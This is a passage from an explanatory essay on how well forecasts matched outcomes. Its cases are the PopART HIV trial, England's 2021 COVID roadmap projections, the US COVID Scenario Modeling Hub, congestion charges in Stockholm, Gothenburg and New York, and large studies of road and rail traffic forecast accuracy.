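The trial's result was very different for arm A. *Impact of a universal testing and treatment intervention on HIV incidence* (Hayes, Donnell and colleagues, 2019) reports incidence, the rate of new infections, in a random sample of adults aged 18 to 44. Incidence was 7% lower in arm A than in arm C, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and 30% lower in arm B than in arm C.

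The trial researchers counted only infections between months 12 and 36, to give the programme a year to get established. Their results are therefore most fairly compared with Cori and colleagues' forecasts for the second and third years, which were slightly higher than the forecasts for all three years.

In *Projected outcomes of universal testing and treatment in a generalised HIV epidemic*, Probert, Sauter and colleagues (2022) describe a later forecast from a more detailed model that simulates individual people. The team registered its analysis plan and lodged its forecasts in a data repository before any member had seen the trial's main result. It then reran the model with the full data.

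| Reduction in new infections compared with arm C | Arm A | Arm B |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast in 2014, years 2 and 3 | 65 to 68% | 27 to 29% |
| Forecast just before the results, months 12 to 36 | 41% (27 to 52) | 30% (16 to 42) |
| Re-run after the results | 27% (6 to 42) | 29% (10 to 43) |
| Observed | 7% (−18 to 26) | 30% (12 to 45) |

(The figures in brackets are 95% intervals.)

For arm B, both advance forecasts were within 3 percentage points of the result. For arm A, the 2014 forecast was about 60 points too high and the later one was 34 points too high. A forecast of no effect would have been closer than either for arm A, but much further off for arm B. Even in the re-run, which should not count as a forecast, the real result for arm A fell in the lowest 3% of simulations.

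### What the lottery controlled for

New infections in arm C fell by about 12% a year without any home visits. At that rate, comparing the same communities two years apart would have shown a fall of about 23% even if the programme had done nothing, and arm A would have looked like a partial success. Comparing the arms with each other removed this general decline from the estimate of the programme's effect, because it affected all three.

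Even in a randomised trial, however, the treatments in different arms can become more alike. Cori and colleagues' forecast assumed that clinics in arms B and C would treat only people with a CD4 count below 350. (CD4 cells are the immune cells that HIV destroys, so a low count means advanced infection.) The national threshold rose to 500 in 2014, and in 2016 both countries began to offer ART to everyone with HIV. For much of the period that counted towards the result, arms A and B therefore had nearly the same programme, and clinics in arm C followed the same treatment rules. The difference in treatment rules that the 2014 model simulated had disappeared by the end of the trial, which is a case of input drift in the policy used for comparison.

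Probert and colleagues included the guideline changes and the actual coverage of the home visits, which probably explains much of the drop from about 66% to 41%, although they also used a different model. Their forecast shared another weakness with the organ simulators. They had no follow-up data from arm C before the results came out, so they compared each simulated community with a copy of itself without the programme, rather than with the real control communities.

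Those control communities had done well. After two years, Hayes and colleagues found that the virus was suppressed in 71.9% of people with HIV in arm A, 67.5% in arm B and 60.2% in arm C, the control arm. The arm C figure is an average across communities, and it is pulled down by one community where only 12 of 41 people had a suppressed virus. Leaving out the group of three communities that includes it, and pooling everyone else, gives 71%, 71% and 69%. Differences this small would probably prevent few infections in arm A or arm B. On this reading, the 30% reduction in arm B needs explaining as much as the 7% reduction in arm A.

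The pooled figures may understate the contrast, because researchers who visited the sample in arm C also offered tests and referred people for care. The wider population there had no such visits. The figures still suggest that the forecasts failed partly because ordinary clinics improved faster than the modellers expected.

### Other explanations for arm A

Hayes and colleagues considered several reasons why arm A might have done worse than arm B. Until 2016, patients in arm A who started ART earlier than the guidelines allowed had to sign a research consent form, which might have deterred some. But treatment coverage at the end was almost the same in both arms, at 81% and 80%. People in arm A might also have taken more sexual risks because they felt protected. Cori and colleagues had identified such a change as one of the two largest sources of uncertainty for arm A, but residents' reports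 of their own behaviour showed no sign of it. *Examining the effect of universal testing and treatment strategies for HIV prevention* (Shook‐Sa, Zivich and colleagues, 2025) cites later work that ruled out greater risk-taking, different rates of migration and poorer adherence to treatment.

Shook-Sa and colleagues also tested whether an unrepresentative sample had affected the result. About 69% of the HIV-negative adults in the sample were women, compared with 54% in the urban population of the same provinces, and the programme seemed to work better for men and for people over 25. They gave more weight to participants from under-represented groups, based on sex, age, employment, alcohol use and other characteristics. This changed the estimated risk of infection in arm A between years one and three from slightly above that in arm C to about 12% below it, though the margin of error still included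 no effect.

This helps show what the programme might achieve in the general population, but it explains little of the forecast's error, because Probert and colleagues had already made their forecast for people like those in the sample. Their re-run for the whole population gave 34% for arm A instead of 27%. The weighting also increased the reduction in arm B to about 42%, which widened the puzzling gap between the two arms. *A survey weighted analysis of HPTN 071 (PopART) primary outcome*, published eight months earlier, had adjusted only for age and sex within the trial communities. It found a 25% reduction in arm B and still no benefit in arm A.

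Infections from outside may have diluted the effect in arms A and B, though the dilution should have been about equal. Cori and colleagues assumed that residents would have only 5% of their sexual contacts with people from neighbouring areas. Genetic comparison of viruses from a similar trial in Botswana suggests that outside infections can matter. *Deep-sequence phylogenetics to quantify patterns of HIV transmission* estimates that 30% of inferred transmissions after the programme began went from control communities into intervention communities and 3% went the other way, with wide margins of error. A national programme would have fewer untreated neighbours, so a trial may understate its benefit. *Unpacking sources of transmission in HIV prevention trials with deep-sequence pathogen data*, published in 2026, presents a way to estimate how many infections come from outside a trial area.

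The remaining explanation is chance, which randomisation limits but does not remove when each arm has only seven communities. Incidence was lower in arm B than in arm C in all seven groups, but lower in arm A than in arm C in only four. Probert and colleagues' re-run could explain one of the three exceptions, a group in which fewer people with HIV in the arm A community knew they were infected when the trial began.

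Because the two programmes were so similar, their combined result may be the best single test of the model. Together, arms A and B had 19% fewer infections than arm C (95% interval 1 to 34%), compared with 28% in the re-run. On this measure, the model appears to have overestimated the reduction in infections by about half, whereas the separate comparisons suggest it was right about one arm and wrong about the other. However, the trial team decided on the combined analysis only after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparisons.

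Forecasts for another trial of universal testing and treatment were also optimistic. Probert and colleagues report that modellers predicted a reduction of 4 to 40% before seeing the trial's results. A re-run afterwards with more data raised the estimate to 43%, further from the observed reduction of 5%.

### England lifts its restrictions

England removed its last legal limits on social contact on 19 July 2021, in the fourth step of a "roadmap" out of lockdown. The whole country changed its rules on the same day, so there was no control group. The projections can be checked against hospital admissions, but not against the effect of the policy.

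Groups at the University of Warwick, Imperial College London and the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine modelled the step for SPI-M-O, the government's advisory committee of epidemic modellers. SPI-M-O's *Summary of further modelling of easing restrictions* (2021), dated 7 July, warned that a wave of admissions as large as that of January 2021 could not be ruled out, though most scenarios showed a smaller one. It gave no probabilities for the scenarios.

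The Warwick group's projections depended heavily on behaviour. In *Road Map Scenarios and Sensitivity*, Keeling, Dyson and colleagues (2021) used a scale of "precautionary behaviour" from 0 (life before the pandemic) to 1 (strict lockdown), and varied how far and how fast it would fall after 19 July.

| Warwick scenario | Peak daily admissions in England (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Slowest return to normal contact | 668 (530 to 951) |
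| Abrupt return | 2,490 (1,270 to 4,760) |
| Abrupt return and less effective vaccines | 6,970 (3,660 to 12,600) |

All the groups' projections went wrong even before the rules changed. UK cases had been rising fast, but they peaked on 15 July and then dropped sharply. SPI-M-O's *Consensus Statement on COVID-19* (2021), a review dated 8 September, acknowledged that the models had not predicted this. It suggested several causes, including school holidays, warm weather, the end of the European football championship and the large number of people isolating after contact with a case.

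Admissions in August matched some of the scenarios, while deaths and the number of patients in hospital were lower than expected. About 6,200 people were in hospital with COVID-19 in early September. If the average stay was nine days, as SPI-M-O had assumed for illustration in July, there were roughly 700 admissions a day, which is close to the peak in the slowest scenario and less than a third of the peak in the abrupt one.

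There were about 250 admissions a day at the start of July, so a forecast of no change would have been about 450 too low. The slowest scenario was much more accurate than that forecast, and the abrupt one was much less accurate. Extending the existing trend would also have been less accurate than assuming no change, since even growth of 3% a day, the low end of SPI-M-O's estimate, leads to roughly 1,900 daily admissions by early September.

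### How fast people resumed contact

The modellers wrongly assumed that people would quickly increase their contacts when restrictions ended. In Imperial's central scenario, contacts roughly doubled on 19 July. Warwick and Imperial later concluded that people had changed their behaviour more gradually, and SPI-M-O agreed that continued working from home had done much to prevent sustained growth.

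Keeling, Dyson and colleagues (2022) review their own six Warwick reports on the roadmap in *Comparison of the 2021 COVID-19 roadmap projections against public health data*. They found that from early 2021 they had repeatedly made the mistake of assuming that behaviour would follow the law. People reacted quickly when the government imposed restrictions but slowly when it removed them. The first reports were also too pessimistic about vaccines, although by July the vaccine estimates had improved and behaviour was the larger problem.

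This diagnosis is uncertain because the Warwick group estimated precautionary behaviour from cases, admissions and deaths rather than observing it directly. If the model was wrong about something else that slows transmission, that error would have distorted the estimate of behaviour. Independent data give the diagnosis some support. In London, the estimates closely followed Google's records of movement at workplaces and stations, although the match was weaker in north-west England. The CoMix survey, which asked people how many others they had met, also showed that adults' contacts had hardly changed since the spring and were still well below normal.

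Keeling and colleagues conclude that the projections were reliable in the medium term, because admissions up to September mostly fell within their 95% intervals. This is a weak test because the intervals are so wide. Together, those for the three scenarios in the table above cover peaks from 530 to 12,600 admissions a day, except for a small gap between 951 and 1,270, so few outcomes would have fallen outside all of them.

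Some of the close matches also came from errors that cancelled, so a close match alone was not a good reason to trust a model. The median of one projection in the Warwick report of March 2021 agreed very well with admissions until late July. The projection assumed far too much social contact, but it also left out the Delta variant, which arrived in May and was about 67% more transmissible than its predecessor. In the May report, the missing variant outweighed the excess contact, and the projection was too low.

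### Scoring a projection that begins with "if"

Epidemic modellers, like SRTR's staff, often object that their projections are not forecasts. A scenario projection describes only what would happen if certain conditions held. *Infectious disease modeling for public health practice*, guidance published in 2025 for US health departments, treats the distinction as essential.

The objection is reasonable, but it doesn't put projections beyond testing. The error of a projection has two parts:

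total error = [S(assumed) − S(actual)] + [S(actual) − O]

Here S(assumed) is the model's result for the scenario, S(actual) is its result under the conditions that occurred, and O is the observed value. The first bracket measures the error from the scenario's assumptions, and the second measures the error from the model. Suppose the model projects 900 admissions for a scenario with 70% of people vaccinated and 600 with the actual figure of 80%, and the observed number is 500. The total error is 400, of which 300 comes from the scenario and 100 from the model.

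The best way to find S(actual) is to rerun the original model with the true conditions, changing nothing else. If nobody does this, the next best option is to score only the scenarios that came close to reality. Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023) took the second approach in *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*, which assessed a US project that combined the work of several modelling teams. Between February 2021 and November 2022, the hub published 14 rounds of projections for cases, hospital admissions and deaths. Most rounds had four scenarios, pairing two values of one uncertain factor, such as vaccine uptake, with two values of another, such as how easily a new variant spread.

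Howerton and colleagues first excluded every week after an unanticipated variant became dominant. This happened in seven of the 14 rounds, on average 22 weeks into the projection, and ruled out 79 of 400 projected weeks. For the remaining weeks, they chose the scenarios whose assumptions about vaccination and variants were closest to the real figures, which left 292 weeks to score.

A fair test of the projections selects scenarios by their assumptions, not their results. Choosing the scenario that best matches hospital admissions and then crediting the model for the match does not test the model. SPI-M-O's September review named the Warwick scenarios that came closest to observed admissions. That was a sensible way to plan for the autumn, but it can't serve as a score for the July projections. A fair score would use the CoMix survey or Google's movement data to choose the scenario, and then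 compare its projected admissions with the observed ones.

### How well the hub did

If a team's 95% intervals are well calibrated, they should contain about 95% of real values. The hub's intervals contained fewer than that, but came much closer than its members' intervals did.

| Share of real values inside the 95% interval | Combined projection | Typical single model |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 79% | 40% |
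| Hospital admissions | 80% | 42% |
| Deaths | 78% | 42% |

Howerton and colleagues call the combined coverage "near target levels". That is generous, because even in weeks when the scenarios were roughly right, actual outcomes fell outside the interval about one time in five instead of the intended one in twenty. The practical error was larger, because officials using the projections at the time did not know which scenario would come true or when the next variant would arrive.

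Combining the models helped because the hub averaged the probabilities that the models assigned to each outcome, after dropping the most extreme values, rather than averaging the ends of their intervals. Suppose one model gives an interval of 100 to 200 admissions and another gives 400 to 500. Averaging the ends gives 250 to 350, a range that is unlikely under both models. Averaging the probabilities gives about 100 to 500, which preserves the disagreement between the models.

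A wide range is easy to hit, so the evaluation also used a score that penalises width. For a single 95% interval from l to u, the standard formula is

score = (u − l) + 40 × (distance by which the real value falls outside)

and lower is better. An interval of 400 to 900 scores 500 if it contains the real value, and 2,500 if the real value is 950. An interval of 500 to 700 scores only 200 when it is right, but 10,200 when the real value is 950. The full measure, the weighted interval score, combines several such intervals. By this measure the combined projection ranked first in 19 of 42 comparisons and in the top three in 39, more often than any single model. It also consistently outperformed the comparison models that Howerton and colleagues used as benchmarks. The gain therefore did not come just from being vague.

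The evaluation has two gaps that matter for policy. In three rounds, one of the two uncertain factors was how strictly people and governments would limit contact, which had also misled the modellers in England. Howerton and colleagues could not check the assumptions about this factor against data. In the last four rounds, they also could not properly check the assumptions about variants that escape immunity, but they treated these scenarios as valid throughout.

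The other gap is that the scores measure only how far projected levels were from observed levels. If a round compared a future with childhood vaccination to one without it, only one could happen, so nobody could check the projected difference. Of the three checks in this section, only PopART measured such a difference.

### When a projection changes behaviour

Defenders of a failed projection sometimes argue that people read that a large wave was coming, became more careful, and so prevented it. This differs from the case of US heart doctors, who were reacting to a new rule and not to a forecast about it.

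On 9 June 2021, SPI-M-O's *Summary of further modelling of easing restrictions* (2021) reported that every model showed a large resurgence if England lifted restrictions on 21 June as planned. The government postponed the step by four weeks. Imperial College London's *England's COVID-19 roadmap successful in balancing transmission and immunity* summarises a later analysis by the Imperial group. The group estimated that opening in June might have led to a peak of more than 3,400 admissions a day, and that the delay cut the potential peak to about a third of that. The June opening never took place, so nobody can check the first figure, and the estimated benefit of the delay rests on the model.

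But the postponement doesn't explain all of the error in the June projections. UnHerd, a British news site, reported on 1 July that just over 250 people a day were entering hospital, compared with more than 600 in the projection. People usually become ill enough for hospital a week or more after infection, so opening on 21 June could hardly have added 350 daily admissions by 1 July. Most of that gap must have had another cause, and the Warwick group's next report points to one. In June the group had assumed that precautionary behaviour under the existing rules was at about 50% of the lockdown level, but the data later suggested about 75%.

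Dates can settle other cases too. According to Keeling and colleagues, the government released each set of reports on the Monday after the modellers presented them, so the July set came out on 12 July. Cases peaked on 15 July. Most people who tested positive that day had caught the virus before they could have read the reports, so the reports did not cause the turn. The "pingdemic", in which a contact-tracing app told huge numbers of people to isolate, contributed to it, and earlier warnings and news of rising cases may have as well. These were responses to the epidemic itself, which an epidemic model can include. The July scenarios explicitly assumed that people would not respond to rising infections, and that omission is a fault in the model.

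When the dates don't settle whether a projection missed because people reacted to it, researchers need a measure of behaviour that doesn't come from the epidemic data, such as a contact survey. This explanation gains support if contacts fell soon after the projection was published, and fell more among people who had heard about it. Modellers can then rerun the original model with the measured contacts. If the error disappears, the change in behaviour explains it, though something other than the projection may have caused that change. If the error remains, the model was wrong for another reason.

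If a forecast stays private until the outcome is fixed, its errors can't be blamed on people reacting to it. Probert and colleagues forecast a 41% reduction in arm A after the infections it covered had happened but before they knew the count, so the forecast could not have changed anyone's behaviour in Zambia or South Africa.

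## Traffic: congestion charges and new roads

SRTR's simulators treat doctors' habits as fixed, and some of their forecasts were wrong because those habits changed. Models of a charge for driving into a city have to predict changes in behavior, since the charge is meant to make people travel differently. Stockholm in 2006 and New York in 2025 each began charging on a known date, after planners had made forecasts, so those forecasts can be checked against the results much as they can for a new allocation rule.

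### How a travel demand model works

A travel demand model estimates how many trips people make, where they go, how they get there and which route they take. West, Börjesson and Engelson (2016), in *Forecasting effects of congestion charges*, describe the Swedish national model, Sampers, which planners used in both Stockholm and Gothenburg. It treats six kinds of trip separately, including work, school and recreation. For choices such as the means of travel, it uses a logit model, which gives each option i the probability

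P(i) = e^V(i) / (e^V(1) + e^V(2) + …)

V is a score for how attractive an option is, and it falls as the option becomes slower or more expensive. The weights behind V come from national travel surveys conducted between 1994 and 2001. SRTR's submodel for organ offers uses the two-option version of the same formula. But in the traffic model, a congestion charge directly lowers the score for driving, so some simulated travellers switch to the train, go somewhere else or stay at home.

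The last step assigns drivers to routes. Each driver takes the route with the lowest total cost

U = αT + βD + C

where T is travel time, D is distance, C is the charge, α is the value the driver puts on time and β is the cost of driving a given distance. Suppose a €1.50 charge saves a ten-minute detour of the same length. Drivers who value their time at more than €9 an hour will pay, and the rest will take the detour.

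The routes determine where traffic is heavy, which changes the travel times that the earlier steps used. The program therefore repeats the calculation with the new times until the results settle, usually by the fourth round. A simulator of heart patients' treatment would need a similar loop. Sampers keeps the amount of freight and professional traffic constant. It also divides trips between peak and off-peak hours in fixed proportions, so it can't show drivers leaving home early to avoid a higher charge.

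### Stockholm, 2006

Stockholm introduced its charge in January 2006 as a seven-month trial before a referendum. Drivers paid 10 to 20 kronor (about €1 to €2), depending on the time of day, whenever they crossed a cordon around the inner city on a weekday. The main bypass remained free.

Eliasson, van Amelsfort and colleagues (2012), in *Accuracy of congestion pricing forecasts*, compared the forecasts with what happened. Eliasson (2014), in *The Stockholm congestion charges*, gives the main figures:

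| Outcome | Forecast | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic across the cordon, all charged hours | −16% | −20% |
| Traffic across the cordon, peak hours | −17% | −19% |
| Public transport passengers | +6% | +4 to 5% |

The predicted effect on traffic was off by 4 percentage points over the whole charged period and by 2 points at the peak. A forecast of no change would have been reasonable, because traffic across the cordon had hardly changed since the early 1990s, but it would have been off by about 20 points.

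The charge almost certainly caused the fall. When the trial ended on 31 July 2006, traffic quickly rose to within 5 to 10% of its 2005 level. When the charge returned in August 2007, traffic fell back to its level during the trial. The city had also added bus services for the trial, but Eliasson attributes at most 0.1 percentage points of the fall to them. There is no similar evidence for the organ policies, because no authority switched a new allocation rule off and on again.

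Planners expected traffic to fall by 10 to 15%, which was also the official target, although the model had predicted more. Eliasson recalls that such a large decrease seemed unreasonable even to the modellers. In surveys before and during the trial, drivers reported changes that added up to a fall of 5 to 10% in private car trips, but the real fall was about 30%. Most of them apparently didn't notice that they were crossing the cordon less often.

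The model did much worse on travel times. It was close for roads that crossed the cordon, but it underestimated the reduction in delays inside the cordon by 34%, and its predictions for roads outside were, in Eliasson's words, "completely off". The cause was the way the model represented congestion. In a static model, the time needed to drive along a stretch of road depends only on the traffic on that stretch. A common formula is

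t = t₀ × [1 + 0.15 × (v/c)⁴]

where t₀ is the time on an empty road, v is the traffic and c is the road's capacity. Nothing in this formula allows a queue at one bottleneck to grow backwards until it blocks the junctions behind it. The charge shortened such queues far outside the city centre, and the model had no way to predict that.

The designers knew about this weakness, so they planned the charge around traffic at the worst bottlenecks and made no official forecast of travel times. That was a sensible use of a limited model. Eliasson and colleagues conclude that the model was good enough to support the right decisions. One of them had led the design of the charge, so they weren't disinterested, but the traffic counts support their conclusion.

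This weakness matters more when judging whether a charge is worth its cost, because the main benefit of a charge is shorter travel times. *The role of volume-delay functions in forecasting and evaluating congestion charging schemes* (2015) reports that errors in a Stockholm model led to a considerable underestimate of the economic benefits. Both studies found that the model underestimated the effect on travel times, but the 2015 paper found that it overestimated the effect on traffic. The two studies may have used different versions of the model or compared different roads, so the 4-point error may not apply to every Stockholm forecast.

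### Gothenburg, 2013

Eliasson and colleagues inferred from Stockholm that if a model predicts that a charge will relieve congestion in another city, the charge most likely will. Drivers' routes were harder to predict in Gothenburg, because the city has fewer natural barriers and many drivers could avoid the charge by taking a longer route.

West and colleagues found that Sampers predicted an 11% fall in peak traffic across the cordon, compared with an actual 12%, and a 14.0% cut in travel times on selected roads, compared with 14.6%. The model underestimated the fall in traffic outside peak hours, as it had in Stockholm. West and colleagues suggest that nearly all commuters who gave up driving switched to public transport, whereas people making leisure trips had more ways to adapt.

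These results come from a re-run, not an advance forecast. West and colleagues updated the land use and road network to 2013 and replaced the congestion formulas. They also adjusted the values drivers place on their time, because the survey estimates did not match how drivers behaved.

The prediction for the peak was probably also close partly because errors cancelled out. A driver who crossed the cordon several times within an hour paid only once. The model predicted that this rule would make about 30% of crossings free, but the real figure was 45%, partly because people made quick round trips that the model didn't account for. Drivers therefore paid for 55% of their crossings, rather than the 70% in the simulation. With the true, lower cost, the model would have predicted a smaller fall in traffic and been less accurate.

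A model that predicts the effect of a new charge well may do worse on the next change. *The Swedish Congestion Charges*, a review of the first ten years, found that later increases in the charges had only small effects on traffic. A planner who assumed that drivers would respond as strongly to an increase as to the original charge would have forecast too large a fall in traffic.

### New York, 2025

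On 5 January 2025, New York began charging vehicles that enter Manhattan at or below 60th Street. The two highways along the rivers stayed free. The Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA), which runs the city's public transport, spends the money on improving it.

According to METRO Magazine, the scheme's environmental assessment forecast that 15.4 to 19.9% fewer vehicles would enter the zone, depending on which of several sets of tolls was used, and that traffic elsewhere in the region would change by between −1.5% and +0.2%. The governor then cut the daytime toll for cars to $9, 60% of the approved rate. A lower toll should deter fewer drivers, so it is fairer to test the low end of the forecast.

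The MTA's *Congestion Relief Zone Tolling First Evaluation Report* (2026) covers most of the first year, and the MTA's *Less Traffic, Better Transit* gives totals for the full year.

| Outcome | Forecast | Observed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles entering the zone | −15.4% to −19.9% | −11% |
| Fewer vehicles per day | 110,000 to 143,000 | about 74,000 |
| Public transport use | +1 to 2% | subway trips into the zone +9% |
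| Net revenue, first year | about $500 million | over $550 million |

The forecast got the direction right, and its low end was off by about 4 percentage points, compared with 11 for a forecast of no change. The error was about as large as Stockholm's, but in the opposite direction. Independent estimates of the fall, in slides from a 2026 webinar by the Transportation Research Board (TRB), a US research organisation, range from 8 to 14%, so even the highest is below the range in the environmental assessment.

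Part of the gap may come from older traffic counts, which often don't separate vehicles that entered the tolled streets from those that stayed on the free highways. Comparisons with earlier years may therefore include drivers who never faced a toll.

Charles Komanoff, a policy analyst who has maintained his own spreadsheet model for nearly two decades, predicted in Tribeca Citizen's *ICYMI, Congestion pricing is back* that the $9 toll would immediately cut traffic by 13 to 14%. That is 2 to 3 points too high if he meant vehicles entering the zone, and 6 to 7 points too high if he meant the distance driven inside it, which fell by 7.1%. His forecast was specifically for the $9 toll, so a change of plan doesn't explain the error.

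The most accurate figure came from a legal requirement and was barely a forecast. Mass Transit's *Congestion pricing to be implemented in New York City starting January 2025* reported that officials expected the $9 toll to cut entries by 10% and the distance driven by 5%. Tax Policy Center's *Congestion Pricing Revived in Manhattan, But Will Its Lower Price Work?* explains that state law set these reductions as minimums.

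Revenue was about $50 million above the original projection, according to 6sqft's *One year of congestion pricing in NYC*. This is consistent with traffic falling less than predicted, since more drivers would then pay the toll. If the revenue forecast assumed a 15.4% fall in traffic, an 11% fall would have raised revenue by about 5%, or roughly half of the excess.

The rise in subway trips is little evidence of whether the public transport forecast was right, because the forecast covered only the toll's effect and the MTA notes that the rise continued a trend from before the toll. Changes in speed are also hard to judge. The MTA reports a rise of 4.6% in the zone and on the toll-free highways, while TRB's slides show trips entirely within the zone speeding up only from 8.45 to 8.50 miles an hour. Speeds rose most at the crossings into the zone, by an average of 23% in the morning. As in Stockholm,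 the charge appears to have helped most where queues used to form.

### Did the traffic go elsewhere?

Residents of the Bronx and other areas feared that lorries would drive around the toll zone and pollute their neighbourhoods. The MTA had also predicted some diversion. According to Streetsblog NYC's *How Congestion Pricing Proved the Haters Wrong* (2026), researchers at Cornell University found no evidence of it in the first six months. They reported that fine particle pollution fell in all five boroughs, with the largest drop inside the zone.

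The MTA's evaluation, by contrast, found no significant change in fine particles or nitrogen oxides around the region. The two differ on whether air quality improved, but neither found that it got worse outside the zone. Pollution is an indirect measure of diverted traffic because it also depends on the weather and on sources other than vehicles. An average for a borough can also miss an increase along one road. Lorry counts on the likely detours would be a better test.

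The number of diverted lorries may have been overestimated on purpose. Streetsblog NYC calls the prediction conservative, and agencies that prepare environmental assessments have good reason to overestimate harm, because opponents can sue them for overlooking it. Stockholm's planners also expected more traffic on the roads around the city, but it didn't appear there either.

### Forecasts for more than a thousand roads

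Congestion charges are rare, so road projects offer many more chances to check forecasts. *Traffic Forecasting Accuracy Assessment Research* (TRB, 2020) compared forecasts with later traffic counts for 1,291 road projects in six US states and four European countries. The US National Cooperative Highway Research Program (NCHRP) sponsored the study, which is NCHRP Research Report 934.

The main measure is the average size of the miss, whether the forecast was too high or too low:

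miss = |count − forecast| / forecast

McCahill (2019), in *How reliable are traffic forecasts?*, reports that the forecast error averaged about 17%. The National Academies give 13.7% for the most accurate agencies with more than a handful of projects and 32% for the least accurate. Overall, the forecasts tended to be too high, according to *Myth Busters*, an article by the transport consultancy Kittelson. But roads that opened in the 1990s carried on average 15% more traffic than forecast.

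McCahill also reports that for 95% of the forecasts, the error was less than the traffic half a lane can carry. This measure is useful because planners often need a forecast to decide how many lanes to build, but forecasts for quiet roads can meet it easily. If planners forecast 4,000 vehicles a day and only 2,000 came, the forecast was double the real figure, yet the difference would be well within the capacity of half a lane.

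All of these figures are level errors, meaning that they compare predicted and actual traffic on a road after it opened. The case for building each road depended on the difference it would make, but nobody can count the traffic there would have been without it. The database therefore can't show how well the models predicted the effects of the roads, although the congestion charges can show this for their own effects.

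The sample may also make forecasts look more accurate than they generally are. Agencies often lose old forecasts, and staff leave during projects that take many years. Agencies that keep good records may well forecast more carefully too.

### Re-running a forecast with the true inputs

An average miss of 17% could come from a poor model or from planners giving it the wrong population, employment or fuel prices. Report 934 uses case studies, which it calls deep dives, to separate these causes. In each one, analysts take a project, replace the assumptions in the original forecast with what actually happened, and see how much of the error disappears. The same division between scenario error and model error applies to epidemic projections.

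Suppose a model predicted 30,000 vehicles a day and the count was 24,000. Rerunning it with the actual number of jobs in the area lowers the prediction to 27,000, and correcting the fuel price as well lowers it to 25,500. Input drift then explains 4,500 of the 6,000-vehicle overestimate, and the remaining 1,500 is the model's own error. Correcting the fuel price first might divide the 4,500 differently between jobs and fuel, because people with jobs react to fuel prices differently from people without them, but the total would be the same.

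The Gothenburg re-run changed the inputs and the congestion formulas together, so it shows how good the improved model is but not why the original forecast was right or wrong. A deep dive into a forecast's errors also requires the original model and its input files. Without them, analysts must estimate each correction from general rules, such as how much traffic usually falls when fuel prices rise by 10%.

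Re-running a model with corrected inputs can also hide a fault in the original ones. If planners chose an unrealistically high population forecast because it helped their case, correcting it will make the model look good, even though the original traffic forecast was misleading. The people who commissioned that forecast may have intended it to mislead.

### Honest mistakes or a motive to exaggerate

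The best-known evidence of such a motive comes from railways. *How (In)accurate Are Demand Forecasts in Public Works Projects?* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl 2013, first published in 2005) covers 210 transport projects in 14 countries. Nine out of ten rail forecasts were too high, by an average of 106%, so the typical line carried about half the expected passengers. (Report 934 divides by the forecast instead of the actual figure, which would make this a miss of about 51%.) Half of the road forecasts were wrong by more than 20%, but the errors went both ways, and roads on average carried slightly more traffic than predicted.

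Honest mistakes should make some forecasts too high and others too low, so when nearly all the errors in a group favour building the project, the forecasts are biased. Flyvbjerg and colleagues conclude that political causes mattered more for rail than for road. A city that wants national money for a railway has to show that people will use it, which gives a forecaster who works for the city, or hopes to again, a reason to predict high ridership.

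Comparing toll roads with free roads helps test the incentive explanation, because the vehicles and modelling methods are much the same but toll-road investors need the revenue. West and colleagues review studies that found traffic was overestimated on toll roads in Europe, the United States and Australia and underestimated on many free roads, which supports the explanation. They also cite more recent work that found toll-road forecasts fairly accurate, possibly because the forecasts had come under scrutiny over the years.

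The way governments choose projects could also produce this one-sided pattern, even if every forecaster were honest and unbiased. Suppose ten cities each propose a line that would carry 10,000 passengers a day, and their forecasts range from 5,000 to 20,000. If the government funds the three lines with the highest forecasts, all three will probably carry fewer passengers than predicted. The forecasts that were too low belong to lines that nobody built, so they are never compared with actual passenger numbers.

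Selection probably contributes, but honest errors would have to be very large for selection alone to make the average rail forecast twice the real figure. A motive to exaggerate more convincingly explains much of the bias in rail and toll-road forecasts. For free roads, where forecasts are sometimes too high and sometimes too low, ordinary uncertainty explains most of the errors.

Incentives can also make forecasts too cautious. The MTA planned to borrow $15 billion against its toll revenue, so overestimating that revenue would have cost it more than underestimating it. In Stockholm, fear of looking foolish seems to have led planners to expect less than their model predicted.

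Flyvbjerg and colleagues found no improvement over the 30 years they studied, while Report 934 found that forecasts had become more accurate. Both can be right because they mostly cover different periods. About 90% of the projects in Report 934 opened in 2003 or later, and the forecasts for its 1990s projects missed by an average of 28%. Report 934 also covers only roads, so it doesn't show whether rail forecasts have improved.

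### Induced traffic

A new road can attract drivers who would not otherwise have made the journey. If a wider road makes driving faster, some people switch from the train, travel to more distant shops or make extra trips, and over time developers build houses that depend on the road. Planners call the result induced traffic. This behavioural response reduces the time that the road saves.

Suppose widening a road would cut a journey from 30 minutes to 20 if the number of drivers stayed the same, but the faster journey attracts enough new drivers to bring the time back up to 25. A model that assumes a fixed number of car trips will predict twice the real saving and too little traffic.

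Models that feed travel times back into people's choices account for part of the extra traffic a new road creates. In Sampers, faster roads can change how often people travel, where they go and whether they drive. But Sampers takes land use as an input, so it leaves out houses and offices built because of the road unless planners add them by hand. It also holds freight fixed, which leaves out extra deliveries, and it omits drivers who return to the rush hour once the queues shorten.

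Models that left out induced traffic could explain the underestimates on free roads and the 15% of extra traffic on roads that opened in the 1990s. Faster economic growth than planners had assumed could also explain them, so they are weak evidence about the cause. The overestimates in Report 934 as a whole don't show that induced traffic is unimportant. Most of the roads it covers opened in 2003 or later, and the recession that began in 2008 reduced driving, which could have hidden the induced traffic.

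In Stockholm, the distance driven in the inner city fell by about 16% after the congestion charge was introduced. Some people had expected drivers already inside the cordon to fill the space left by the cars the charge removed. Börjesson, Eliasson and colleagues (2012), in *The Stockholm congestion charges*, found that the charge's effect on traffic grew slightly over the first five years, after allowing for outside factors such as employment and fuel prices. A charge can prevent new traffic from filling the freed space, as it can on a widened road, because each new driver who crosses the cordon also has to pay.

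### Ranges and archives

Planners usually give decision-makers a single number for future traffic, even though they know that a typical forecast misses by 17%. A review of past forecasts for the Minnesota Department of Transportation, published in 2009, recommended using ranges instead. Report 934 supplies a way to calculate them from the record. A technique called quantile regression fits a line to past projects so that a chosen share of the counts, such as 5% or 95%, falls below it:

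count at quantile q = a(q) + b(q) × forecast

If the two lines give 13,000 and 27,000 for a forecast of 20,000 (again with invented numbers), about nine in ten similar projects ended up within that range. The method doesn't require knowing why past forecasts were wrong, but it requires hundreds of them, and future projects have to resemble the past ones. SRTR could not use this method for organ allocation because only a handful of rule changes have both a forecast and a known result.

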